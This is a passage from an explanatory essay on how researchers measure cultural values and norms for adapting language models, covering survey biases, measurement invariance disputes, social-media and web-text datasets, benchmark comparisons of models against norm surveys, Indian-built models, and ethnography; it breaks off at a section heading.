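People also give answers that make them look good, and some groups do so more than others. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) finds a strong halo bias in American answers, meaning that people rate themselves favourably on one trait after another. After a statistical correction for this bias, Japanese respondents scored higher than Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lower on neuroticism and agreeableness. Halo bias is a second explanation, alongside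 reference groups, for misleading self-ratings, and naming a comparison group would not correct it. In the WVS's mostly face-to-face interviews, the risk of flattering answers is probably greatest for questions such as whether parents may beat their children.

Translation can change a question's meaning. A translator could render "duty" in the item on parents with a word for a legal obligation or a word for a moral one, and a respondent could honestly agree with one version and disagree with the other. Teams usually guard against this with back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into the original language and the team compares the versions. But a sentence can pass this check and still work badly. WHO warns that metaphors may not be equally useful everywhere, and that questions about how life will be in five years may not function as well in some cultures.

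### What people say and what they do

People's answers about themselves can be a poor guide to their conduct. A man may sincerely believe that he owes his mother a home and still not give her one. The same problem can affect comparisons between nations. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* compared behavioural and demographic indicators of conscientiousness with three national measures of the trait: self-reports, peer reports, and perceptions of national character. The indicators correlated strongly with perceptions of national character, but not with self-reports or peer reports.

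If we judge by behavior, average self-reports, rather than national stereotypes, were misleading about conscientiousness. Earlier research had often found that the two did not match, and one obvious interpretation, as Replication Index notes, is that the stereotypes are wrong. Perceptions can still be wrong about other traits, and conscientiousness is not a value in Schwartz's sense.

Heine and colleagues describe a similar gap within the United States. Southerners and Northerners differ only slightly in what they say about physical aggression, but more clearly in archives, field studies, physiological measures and behaviour. They also cite research in which attitudes matched behaviour less closely among East Asians than among North Americans. If that holds generally, the same answer predicts behaviour better in some countries than in others, so a developer can't apply one correction everywhere.

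### Can researchers compare the scales across countries?

Researchers often combine several WVS questions into one scale, as Inglehart and Welzel did for their map. Suppose a scale averages people's acceptance of divorce and of abortion. If people who accept one usually accept the other in Sweden, but the two are unrelated in another country, the average may not mean the same thing in both places. Tests of measurement invariance check whether answers to the items in a scale are related in the same way in every country.

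The political scientists Alemán and Woods ran such tests on WVS value scales and in 2016 questioned whether the scales were comparable across countries. *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016) recalls a similar attempt by Rudnev and a colleague, in which the countries differed so much that the statistical models did not converge on a solution.

Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reply that the critics use the wrong standard and that a scale is valid if it predicts what it should predict. Their example is emancipative values, a WVS measure of support for personal freedom and equality. They argue that the components of such a measure can correlate only weakly among individuals even though its national averages are strongly linked to other features of societies. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses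 my criticism*, Welzel complains that scholars discard useful measures because they treat internal coherence as the gold standard.

Welzel also thinks that the tests raise false alarms. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the problem to scales having a fixed top and bottom. Answers about the duty of care show how this could happen. Nearly all Chinese answers are in the top two of the five options, with a standard deviation of 0.55 points, while German answers spread over the whole scale, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Chinese answers have less room to vary with answers to any other question, so the link between two questions could look weaker in China even if everyone there understood both exactly as Germans do.

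Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, 2023) call several of these arguments conceptually and statistically incorrect, and give two examples in which ignoring invariance substantially distorts the conclusions. Part of the dispute is about what a value scale is. Answers should rise and fall together if they are symptoms of one underlying attitude, as a cough and a fever are symptoms of flu. They don't have to if the researcher builds the scale from separate parts, as an index of household wealth adds up a car, a house and savings. Welzel holds that value scales combine separate parts in this way, and Meuleman and colleagues disagree. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (*Against the Mainstream*, 2023) responded with what they present as a mathematical proof of the arithmetic problem. Zhirkov and Welzel (*Rethinking Measurement Equivalence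 in Comparative Political Research*, 2024) then used questions on sexual emancipation to examine how the quality of measurement varies between countries.

Both sides can be right about different uses. If a national average predicts other facts about a country, that is a good reason to use it to rank countries. But a Chinese and a German respondent with the same score may still mean different things, which matters for a chatbot because it advises individuals. Training on single questions, as CultureLLM does, doesn't avoid the problem. People can still understand a single question differently, but this test can't detect that because it needs several related items.

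### Hofstede's scores and their critics

One objection to Hofstede's data, raised by the management scholar Brendan McSweeney in 2002, is that employees of one company cannot represent their nations. Hofstede answered that he had measured differences between nations, and that matched samples suit this purpose because people who do similar jobs for the same employer differ mainly in nationality. Heine and colleagues add that this may have worked because IBM staff shared a reference group. If staff everywhere compared themselves with the same company style, their answers would be easier to compare.

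But Heine and colleagues doubt that the individualism score measures individualism. Six questions about an ideal job account for most of the score. Wanting time for one's personal life raises it, while wanting training, or good lighting and ventilation, lowers it, and it is not clear why wanting good ventilation would indicate collectivism. The score also correlates at −0.67 with power distance, which is supposed to be a separate dimension, and Hofstede derived both from the averages of only 40 countries.

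Schwartz used a broader list of values and surveyed teachers and students, but some of his rankings are surprising. On a scale that includes pleasure and enjoying life, East Germany came third out of 38 countries and Italy came second from last. Heine and colleagues argue that without an outside standard, nobody can tell whether the popular image of Italy is wrong or the answers are misleading. Hofstede's scores do correlate with outside measures, but a developer who wants a model to suit a "collectivist" country learns little from the scores about which replies to change.

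### Do general values predict judgements about concrete situations?

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected questionnaire answers and situated judgements from the same people. A situated judgement is what a person says should be done in a concrete situation. Their dataset, Re3Culture, dates from October 2026 and covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They report more than 700 participants, with a detailed count of 924, including 342 in Singapore. All completed a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values and a 24-item one on Hofstede's dimensions. Local firms recruited people of varied ages, regions and ethnic groups who had lasting ties to each culture, but didn't try to match the national population exactly. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models.

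Participants made 6,402 situated judgements, covering 706 to 1,500 different questions per country. They averaged 12.7 judgements each, which implies that only about 500 people took part in this stage. They chose questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get different answers elsewhere. For each question, they selected the values that mattered, ranked them and wrote a response. One question was whether a person should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight.

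To compare the two kinds of evidence, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign every selected value to one of Schwartz's ten categories. If a participant ranks a self-direction value above a tradition value, her questionnaire predicts this correctly if she also scored higher on self-direction than on tradition. Across all such comparisons, people's questionnaires predicted the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's own questionnaires did better than those of participants with dissimilar values, so they contained some information, but very little.

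Several features of the test would pull the figure towards 50% even if people had stable priorities. GPT-5.4 had to put each value into exactly one category, although "maintaining social harmony and stability" could belong to conformity or to security. Most of the options came from text generated by language models, though participants could add their own. The Schwartz questionnaire has only about two items per value. Participants picked their own scenarios from a pool filtered for questions on which reasonable people set different priorities. The test also compares only the values that a participant selected, usually about three, and ignores the ones left out, which a questionnaire might predict better. The rankings may also have been partly arbitrary. When a language model compared them with the written responses, about 35% of the responses clearly followed the ranking, while another 60%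 fitted the selected values without showing their order.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much such errors could hide. If they reverse a share e of the comparisons at random, then

observed accuracy = 0.5 + (true accuracy − 0.5) × (1 − 2e).

If errors reversed a quarter of the comparisons, an observed accuracy of 0.53 would mean a true accuracy of 0.56. For the true accuracy to be 0.80, errors would have to reverse 45% of them, close to the 50% expected from random answers. So noise may well explain part of the weak link, but the questionnaire is probably a poor guide to which of several relevant values a person will put first. A country's average answers may still predict its average judgements, because averaging over many people removes much of the individual noise. This matters because most cultural adaptation uses national data.

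Participants' priorities also changed with the subject. On law, rights and social justice, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153, as shares of the total). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115). Some of this reversal may be due to differences in the options each question offered, but no single ranking of values could fit both results. The communities also differed in the topics they chose. Singaporeans picked religious questions about two percentage points more often than the average of the four communities, and Chinese participants picked family questions 1.3 points more often.

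### Personal views and perceived community views

Re3Culture also measures how much variation a national average hides. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average distance between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The first figure may be inflated because averages for small groups vary more by chance, and the second would be larger for a worldwide selection than for the four Asian countries studied. Still, groups of different ages or regions within one of these cultures can differ about as much as the cultures differ from each other. Subgroups also represented their community less well than random samples did.

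Participants answered every question twice, once for themselves and once for what they believed their community valued. On the question about keeping in the background, one Singaporean put modesty and restraint first for the community, but personally put rewarding competence and achievement first. Across the dataset, the two sets of answers were similar but not identical. Yao and colleagues warn that beliefs about a community may repeat stereotypes or lag behind changes in what people privately want. But in the research on conscientiousness, perceptions of a nation tracked behaviour better than self-reports did. A chatbot needs the community answers to say what the neighbours will think, while the personal answers are a better guide to what the user may want. The WVS item on parents doesn't separate personal values from perceived community expectations.

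Language models that imitated these communities came closer to the perceived views than to the personal ones in nearly all cultures. They also matched adults under 45 better than older people, and varied less than the human groups. Yao and colleagues tested nine general models, five regional ones and 22 culturally trained versions of Qwen3.5-27B. Asking the models to play a member of the culture improved their questionnaire answers, but did not consistently improve their value priorities in concrete situations.

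Preference data, an alternative to questionnaires, may reveal little about people's values. Yao and colleagues examined PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated models' responses and explained their ratings. In 775 conversations about values or controversial topics, GPT-5.4 classified 11.4% of the explanations as mentioning agreement with the user's values, 55.7% as mentioning helpfulness and 29.5% as mentioning factual quality. People may call a response helpful partly because they agree with it, so values could influence ratings more than these figures suggest. However, people did not mention values steadily more often as the two responses differed more in the values they expressed. The shares were 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%, from the most similar quarter of response pairs to the most different.

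People with different values can also give the same final answer. Two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours should not pressure anyone to set the air-conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave, but one prioritised educating people with facts and the other the freedom to choose one's own life. They might well disagree if the heatwave threatened the power supply, and a model trained only on their shared answer could not predict that.

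### Abstract questions and self-reported answers

Some critics of surveys complain that the questions are too abstract. Surveys can address this by asking about concrete situations, as the Global Study of Everyday Norms does. In the 1997 study that Heine and colleagues describe, ratings of general values explained almost none of the differences between China and America that experts predicted, but answers about concrete scenarios matched the predictions. Instead of asking whether children have a duty of care to their parents, an interviewer could describe a man with a widowed mother, a spare room and a wife who is doubtful about the mother moving in, and ask what he should do. Respondents would then rely less on their own idea of "care".

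The other complaint is that the answers are self-reports, and more detail does not change that. A man can recommend taking the mother in because it sounds dutiful, or because he has never had to take in his own. Re3Culture has the same limit, since its situated judgements record what people say should happen. Researchers need data on what families do to learn whether sons take their mothers in and what happens in the house afterwards.

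## What can text corpora contribute?

A survey covers only what a researcher thought to ask. Some of what people write to each other, with no researcher involved, also shows how they live. Suppose a woman in Chennai complains on a parents' forum that her mother-in-law has taken over the kitchen, a complaint that no question in the World Values Survey would have drawn out of her. A reader learns that the two live together, that they disagree about who runs the kitchen, and that the writer feels able to say so to strangers.

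Text corpora include text by members of a culture, such as local news, novels and most forum threads. They also include text about a culture, such as an encyclopedia article on the Indian family, etiquette guides, and the Wikipedia articles and NormAd stories that Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues used as training data. Text about a culture is easier for a program to find because it names the group and states the norm. A woman in Chennai who posts about living with her mother-in-law has no reason to explain that daughters-in-law often share a house with their husband's mother, since her readers know. A model has to infer this norm from her post, but it can also learn about the resentment that an etiquette guide would leave out.

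Developers who want text by members of a culture need to know who wrote it, but large web collections usually record only a page's language. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign regions to 30.9 billion web documents using clues in their addresses, such as country endings and language settings. They could label only 25.6% of the documents. In a sample of pages that declared a region, even their most confident labels matched it just 41% of the time. An Egyptian recipe written in Arabic, for example, may sit on a French server under a .com address. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore warn against treating the label as the author's location or culture.

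### Turning posts into descriptions of practices

Social media offers a compromise, because ordinary people there sometimes talk about culture explicitly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, collected 34,000 TikTok posts and 720,000 English comments from 2019 to 2023 under the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". They processed them in six steps:

1. A small classifier, which they trained on 280 hand-labelled examples, picks out the comments that concern culture. It was right on 79% of 100 test comments.
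2. The language model Llama-2-70B fills in a form for each comment. The fields include the cultural group, the setting, who acts towards whom, and what each of them does. From "In Japan, people do not give tips", it should extract Japanese people as the group and not tipping as the behaviour. Its accuracy across fields was 82%.
3. A clustering program brings together forms with similar meanings and drops any cluster with fewer than five.
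4. A version of Mixtral-8x7B writes one summary for each remaining cluster.
5. The share of comments in the cluster that agree with the practice becomes its agreement score.
6. Automatic filters and human checks remove offensive material and personal details.

This process produced 11,754 structured descriptions covering 730 cultural groups, and a similar process on Reddit produced another 11,236. Because the form lets the model enter any group that a comment mentions, the collection includes Californians, Italian Americans and international students, groups that a national average does not show separately.

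The agreement score records some of the disagreement that a reference work would leave out. Some South Africans, for example, are frustrated at having to work out prices and taxes separately, while others see no problem. But the score can't replace a response distribution, because people who comment on culture-shock videos aren't a representative sample of any population, and a cluster may contain only five of them. The team's annotators judged 84.5% of a TikTok sample to be meaningful and found related information online for 93.3%. Shi and colleagues chose this second check because individual experiences are hard to verify, but a popular misconception would easily pass it.

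Training on the collection helped a little. GPT-4 scored how well each reply conveyed the practice, on questions built from descriptions that the models had not trained on. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct's score rose from 66.9 to 68.7, and Llama-2-7B-chat's from 62.5 to 64.7. The Llama model's similarity to national opinion on GlobalOpinionQA also rose by about two points. However, on a test of how Americans and Indians interpret sentences, the Mixtral version that scored best on the team's own questions lost 3.6 points on American interpretations and 5.4 on Indian ones. These models are now old, and gains this small are inconclusive even for them.

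### What people leave unwritten

Every description in CultureBank exists because someone noticed a cultural difference. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that methods for building such collections can therefore only learn stereotypes. Their example is the American Midwest, where people call a fizzy drink "pop" instead of "soda". A Midwesterner who orders a pop shows where she is from without trying to, while the remark "Midwesterners say pop" reflects what the person making it knows about Midwesterners. A program that mines explicit talk about cultures collects such remarks, so it learns mainly how the writers see the group.

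Data from social media posts also misses whatever people don't think to remark on. A family that has always lived with the grandmother is unlikely to post about it under "#cultureshock", but a foreign daughter-in-law might. The only record of how the family lives would then be her account of what surprised her.

"Stereotype" is a technical term here for an association that people talk about, and it may well be accurate. For example, Midwesterners do say "pop". But people can keep repeating an association after it stops being true. Pittsburgh's reputation for unpretentious, sports-loving people goes back to its immigrant working class, while many of its present residents work in health care or universities. A model trained on such remarks about Pittsburgh could not learn from them that the city had changed.

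Zhou and colleagues accept that the datasets are useful, because reputations usually have some connection to conduct. A widely shared remark is probably enough for a tourist who wants to know about tipping in Japan, but a man whose widowed mother wants to move in needs to know things that his neighbours would find too obvious to mention.

The objection has less force against text by members of a culture who are writing about something else. Zhou and colleagues recommend studying exchanges in which people enforce or dispute a norm. In one, a Latina high-school student asks another in Spanish what she is looking at, and the second replies that the first doesn't speak Spanish well enough to use it on her. The insult makes sense only if speaking Spanish is a mark of being Mexican, which neither girl states. Forum threads contain plenty of such quarrels, and replies and votes show how others judged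 them. But a form with fields for "group" and "behaviour" is poorly suited to extracting a norm that no one in the thread stated.

### How much of the training text concerns culture?

Language models are trained on both kinds of text during pretraining, before anyone adapts them. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) estimated how much pretraining text concerns culture and how that share changes in later stages of training. They used the language model Command-A to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by type of cultural content, subject, task and place, and a program to identify the language.

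| Dataset | Use in training | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Learning to follow instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Learning which responses are better | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Learning to reason | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues describe this pattern as a funnel, with the share declining at each stage, although it is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci. Much of the drop comes from the choice of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci samples and 89% of the OpenThoughts samples, and equations rarely refer to a particular country. But the share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it was 88% in CulturaX and 49% in Dolci.

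The method probably exaggerates the contrast. Command-A read whole documents in the pretraining data but only the user's side in the other datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. The CulturaX sample also contained 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, which doesn't match the language mix of the full corpus.

Annotators did not agree well on what counts as cultural. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For the type of cultural content, alpha was 0.32 in English and ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. For location, it was above 0.7 in most languages. With tags this uncertain, the difference between 12% and 18% may mean nothing, but a fall from 65% to below 1% is too large to dismiss.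 A harder problem is that a question can depend on culture without looking cultural. A man who asks whether his mother should move in mentions no country, dish or holiday, so annotators could reasonably disagree about his question, and a filter that kept only obviously cultural text might discard it.

Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered, but the share of cultural content soon levelled off. Coverage was also uneven within a language. Among the cultural samples in Portuguese for which Command-A identified a place, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. In Arabic, Egypt had the largest share at 19%, and Morocco had 6%. A developer who adds more Arabic text to help Moroccan users will mostly add text about other countries.

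How developers collect the data seems to matter more than how many languages it covers. The Aya Dataset, a much smaller set of instructions written by a multilingual community, had cultural content in 68% of its samples.

### Training with cultural tags

Sahu and colleagues also tried two ways of using the tags in training. They used Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and a version of the Dolci data with translations into 66 other languages. In one, they kept only the samples with cultural content, about 475,000 out of 3.1 million, and fine-tuned the finished model on them. The model's accuracy on NormAd rose by 0.2 points, while its score on a mathematics test fell by 5.0.

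The other way kept all the data and wrote the tags next to the prompts and answers. The researchers randomly left out many of the tags during training, which was meant to make the model learn them instead of just copying them. This model was more accurate than one trained on the same data without tags on NormAd (73.4% vs. 65.4%) and on BBQ, a test of social bias (47.3% vs. 41.3%). It was slightly less accurate on BLEnD, which asks for everyday facts about cultures (29.0% vs. 30.0%).

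The tags added few facts about any culture, so the gain on NormAd suggests that the untagged model had knowledge it wasn't using. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*. It is also unclear which tags helped, since they covered subject, task, language and place as well as the type of cultural content. The tagging prompt included example items from NormAd and BBQ, so the tags may suit those two tests unusually well.

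### Size and pattern are different errors

Tags show what a model had the opportunity to learn. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) examines what four models know about everyday conduct by comparing their estimates with the Global Study of Everyday Norms. In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate behaviours are in different situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Its 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating five times for each scenario.

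A model can get the differences between societies wrong in two ways. The made-up ratings below, of arguing at a party in four societies, show why it can make one error without the other.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | | |
| Model X | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model Y | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

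The size ratio is

size ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies ÷ standard deviation of the survey averages,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the numbers spread. Model X ranks the societies perfectly but makes them look too similar, and doubling its estimates would correct it. Model Y has the right spread and assigns it to the wrong societies. No rescaling can repair that, and a traveller who relied on model Y would expect society B to be the most tolerant of arguments when it is stricter than C or D.

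The real models made both errors. Averaged over the 150 scenarios, they estimated differences between societies at only 0.43 to 0.49 times the surveyed size. Their mean correlations with the surveyed pattern were 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.24 for GPT-5.4, 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correcting for chance variation in the survey and in the models' answers raised these correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

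A general reluctance to give extreme numbers does not explain this, because within a single society the models spread their ratings over the scenarios more widely than the survey did. Those ratings also correlated with the survey at 0.83 or higher. The models reproduce the differences in acceptability that hold nearly everywhere, so a test in one country would make them look accurate and could easily miss how poorly they capture where that country is unusual.

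The survey is an imperfect benchmark. About 70% of respondents were students, their average age was 28, and they were not randomly sampled. Eriksson and colleagues compared three values from the same survey with nationally representative data and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 across countries. Students' averages were almost identical to those of the full sample, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. The overrepresentation of students therefore probably doesn't explain the low correlations, though a representative survey of everyday norms would be a stronger test.

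### Why kissing and not talking?

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's average correlation with the surveyed pattern was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of accuracy across behaviours was nearly the same for the other three models. Eriksson and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 was more accurate where respondents tended to see vulgarity as the problem. They registered this as a prediction before testing the other three models, and it held in all of them, even after allowing for how much societies differed on each scenario.

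One explanation is that text records what people remark on. Guidebooks, newspapers and religious authorities discuss public kissing at length, while hardly anyone writes about how acceptable it is to talk on a bus in Peru compared with Poland. This pattern would follow from Zhou and colleagues' argument. But the experiment did not measure how often texts discuss each behaviour, and Eriksson and colleagues call their interpretation provisional because it rests on 15 behaviours. Another possible explanation is that a model might rank societies on kissing from a general idea of how religious or conservative they are, but have no such shortcut for reading newspapers. To test between these explanations, researchers could count discussions of each behaviour in a training corpus and check whether those counts predict accuracy better than vulgarity does.

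Asking in the local language made a modest difference. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and widened the differences between societies, though these remained too small. In a test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the extra variation matched the real differences more closely for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic. Arabic text evidently hadn't taught the models to tell these two societies apart, at least not in a way that prompting could reveal. Eriksson and colleagues cannot say whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to turn it into numbers.

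### Accurate across countries, unreliable over time

A study from the same month looks much more favourable to the models. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5 to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the WVS questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, then compared the estimates with the survey results on the map. When the prompt named a country, the models missed its latest surveyed position by only 0.15 to 0.24 units on average. For scale, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The estimates also mostly preserved the distances between countries.

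The two results are compatible if models have learned far more about broad values than about everyday conduct. Journalists and scholars have written about religion, abortion and obedience in different countries for decades, often citing the WVS, so a model may partly be reproducing published survey results. Each position on the map also combines several questions, so errors on single questions can cancel out. A developer therefore learns little from a low error on the map about whether the model can predict how people in a country behave at a party.

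The same models were much worse at estimating how values had changed over time. When the prompt named a country but no year, their answers most closely matched a survey that was on average 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction since about 1999, the typical model estimate captured between 45% and 68% of the change. Most of the 40 countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that predicted this shift for every country would usually get the direction right.

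Daryani and colleagues tested whether each model's estimates captured when a country had changed. They shuffled the estimated changes among the periods between surveys, which should make the estimates fit worse if the original timing was right. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash passed this test in every version of the analysis. Six countries had reversed course: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The four models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 model-country pairs.

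Eriksson and colleagues found something similar for everyday norms by comparing their survey with one from the early 2000s in 26 societies. Always guessing that a scenario had become more acceptable would have been right 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time, and the other three models did worse than that guess would have.

A text corpus makes this kind of error likely, though neither study traced it to the training data. Old pages stay online next to new ones, and a model trained on both has no clear sign of which attitude is newer. Surveys that repeat their questions have an advantage here, but developers can reduce the problem by keeping dates with the text, as Shi and colleagues do for the descriptions in CultureBank.

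### Does better command of the language help?

If models fit a culture poorly because they were trained on too little text from it, models that are better at its language should fit it better. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with three sizes of Google's Gemma model (2 to 27 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying people on a topic, used GPT-3.5-turbo to label the imagined replies as for or against, and compared the results with the WVS and its European counterpart.

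Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills had a better fit in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the models with better language skills had a worse fit. Five of the six models matched American values more closely than local ones when answering in Dutch, as did three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

The strongest predictor of a good fit was whether a model gave similar answers when asked about the same topic again. This is partly a statistical effect, since answers that change at random can't correlate strongly with anything. The study included only three models in each family, too few to establish much about the effect of language skill itself. Language skill is also only an indirect sign of how much local text a model was trained on, because a model can learn good Danish from translated instruction manuals.

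### Six models for India

Studying models built for one country comes closer to testing the effect of local data. Agarwal and colleagues compared the six Indian models named earlier with six general ones: GPT-4o, Aya-8B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-3.1-24B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of their four tasks concerned values. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, no model landed in India's quadrant. Sarvam-M-24B came closest among the Indian models, but Mistral-3.1-24B, the general model it was built from, was closer.

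The second task used 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Three of the Indian models leaned towards American answers and the other three leaned neither way. On whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 30% of Indians surveyed answered "very good" and 17% "very bad", while Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad". That answer isn't necessarily an error about India, because the prompt did not mention India and many developers would want their model to oppose military rule. But the Indian models' scores hardly moved when the prompt told them to answer as an average person in India, which is more telling.

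The other two tasks were about practices. All 12 models answered CulturalBench's 20 questions about the United States more accurately than its 46 about India, but the American questions may be easier. Comparing an Indian model with the general model it was developed from avoids that problem.

| General model → Indian model | Correct on India | Correct on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B → Gajendra-7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
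| Llama-2-7B → Airavata-7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma-7B → Aryabhatta-8B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B → Sarvam-M-24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Of the Indian models, only Aryabhatta showed more knowledge of India than its base model. On NormAd's 29 Indian scenarios, when the prompt named only the country, the Indian models averaged 38.6%, compared with 33% for guessing. Sarvam-M scored 35%, while its base model, Mistral, scored 61%. For example, Sarvam-M judged it acceptable for a guest to pass the salt with only her left hand, which Mistral had correctly identified as rude in India. Agarwal and colleagues counted unusable replies as wrong, so some of this drop could be due to the form of the answers, as it was for Llama and Gemma after training on NormAd alone. But Sarvam-M improved by four points on the American scenarios, where a problem with form should also have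 lowered its score.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested how the models affect people's writing. They asked 115 Indians to write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for a holiday. Twenty-four wrote without help. As they typed, the rest saw suggestions from GPT-4o (36 people), Sarvam-M (29), or Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian (26). The researchers converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how similar the assisted texts were to the unassisted ones on the same subject. Average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with the added instruction. The Indian model's advantage is statistically detectable but very small.

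For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still wrote about "spices that tell a story". That phrase could come from a tourist brochure, and a person would be unlikely to use it to describe her own dinner.

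### Was it the wrong text or too little of it?

The Indian models had mostly not been trained on much local text, so these results are not strong evidence against using it. The developers of Nanda-10B, Airavata-7B and Gajendra-7B machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages and added only small amounts of original Hindi, such as 6,000 WikiHow articles. Translation changes the language of an American question about planning a barbecue, but not its subject. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this limited additional training can't outweigh pretraining text that comes overwhelmingly from Western internet users.

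Their explanation fits the three translated cases well, but two other models make it less certain. Aya-8B was trained on a sizeable multilingual collection, and Krutrim-2-12B was apparently pretrained from scratch by an Indian company, yet both models' answers still leaned towards American opinion. Neither case rules out the explanation, because a multilingual collection may contain little that Indians wrote about their own lives, and a company in India can train on the same web pages as companies elsewhere. Language labels can't distinguish such writing from other text, and they don't identify the many Indians who write in English. Among CulturaX's cultural samples in English with an identifiable place, 8% were about India, the second-largest share after the United States.

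Researchers could test whether the Indian models fail because they lack text written by Indians. They could train three copies of one base model on equal amounts of text, one on translated English instructions, one on articles about India, and one on posts and stories by Indians from identified communities, then repeat the comparison with larger amounts. If the third copy pulled ahead as the amount grew, a shortage of such text would explain the failure. If it still made American suggestions, such as a barbecue on Independence Day, after training on a great deal of this text, collecting more would be a poor use of a developer's money.

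## What can ethnography contribute?

People's behavior shows norms that they leave out of their writing, so a researcher can learn many of these norms by living among them. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) describes anthropological fieldwork as a stay of one to three years in which the researcher joins in daily life and takes detailed notes. This method is called participant observation, and the resulting written account is an ethnography. Bronisław Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea from 1915 to 1918, established the method.

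Suppose an ethnographer rents a room for a year on the street where the man with the widowed mother lives. Every family tells her that the eldest son takes a parent in. Over the year, she sees that the daughter who lives nearest does most of the cooking and accompanies the parent to the doctor. The neighbours excuse a son who works abroad but gossip about one who lives two streets away, though nobody states this difference as a rule. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only that children owe their parents care.

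The anthropologist Clifford Geertz wanted ethnographers to write thick description, which records what people do along with its context and its meaning to them. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the example of an eyelid closing quickly. The movement may be a twitch, a wink, or a parody of someone else's wink, and all three could look the same on film. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what the person intended and what a wink means in that group. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, add that a description isn't thick just because it is in words. A long written list of what happened at a wedding, for example, can leave out why any of it mattered.

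Geertz applied the idea to cockfights in Bali. On the surface, men bet on which of two birds will kill the other. The fights were illegal, yet the men taking part were often the most respected in the community, and in Schmer-Galunder's retelling an owner might stake much of a year's income at even odds on a bird that was plainly weaker. The bet is a foolish way to try to win money, but it makes sense to someone who knows that the owner is showing his loyalties and saving face. Neither a survey item on whether gambling is acceptable nor a complete record of the bets would capture this.

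Ethnographic accounts are detailed but narrow. An ethnographer may be able to explain why people on one street excuse a son who lives abroad, but she can't say what share of the country would excuse him, and a colleague might interpret the same street differently.

### An indexed library of ethnographies

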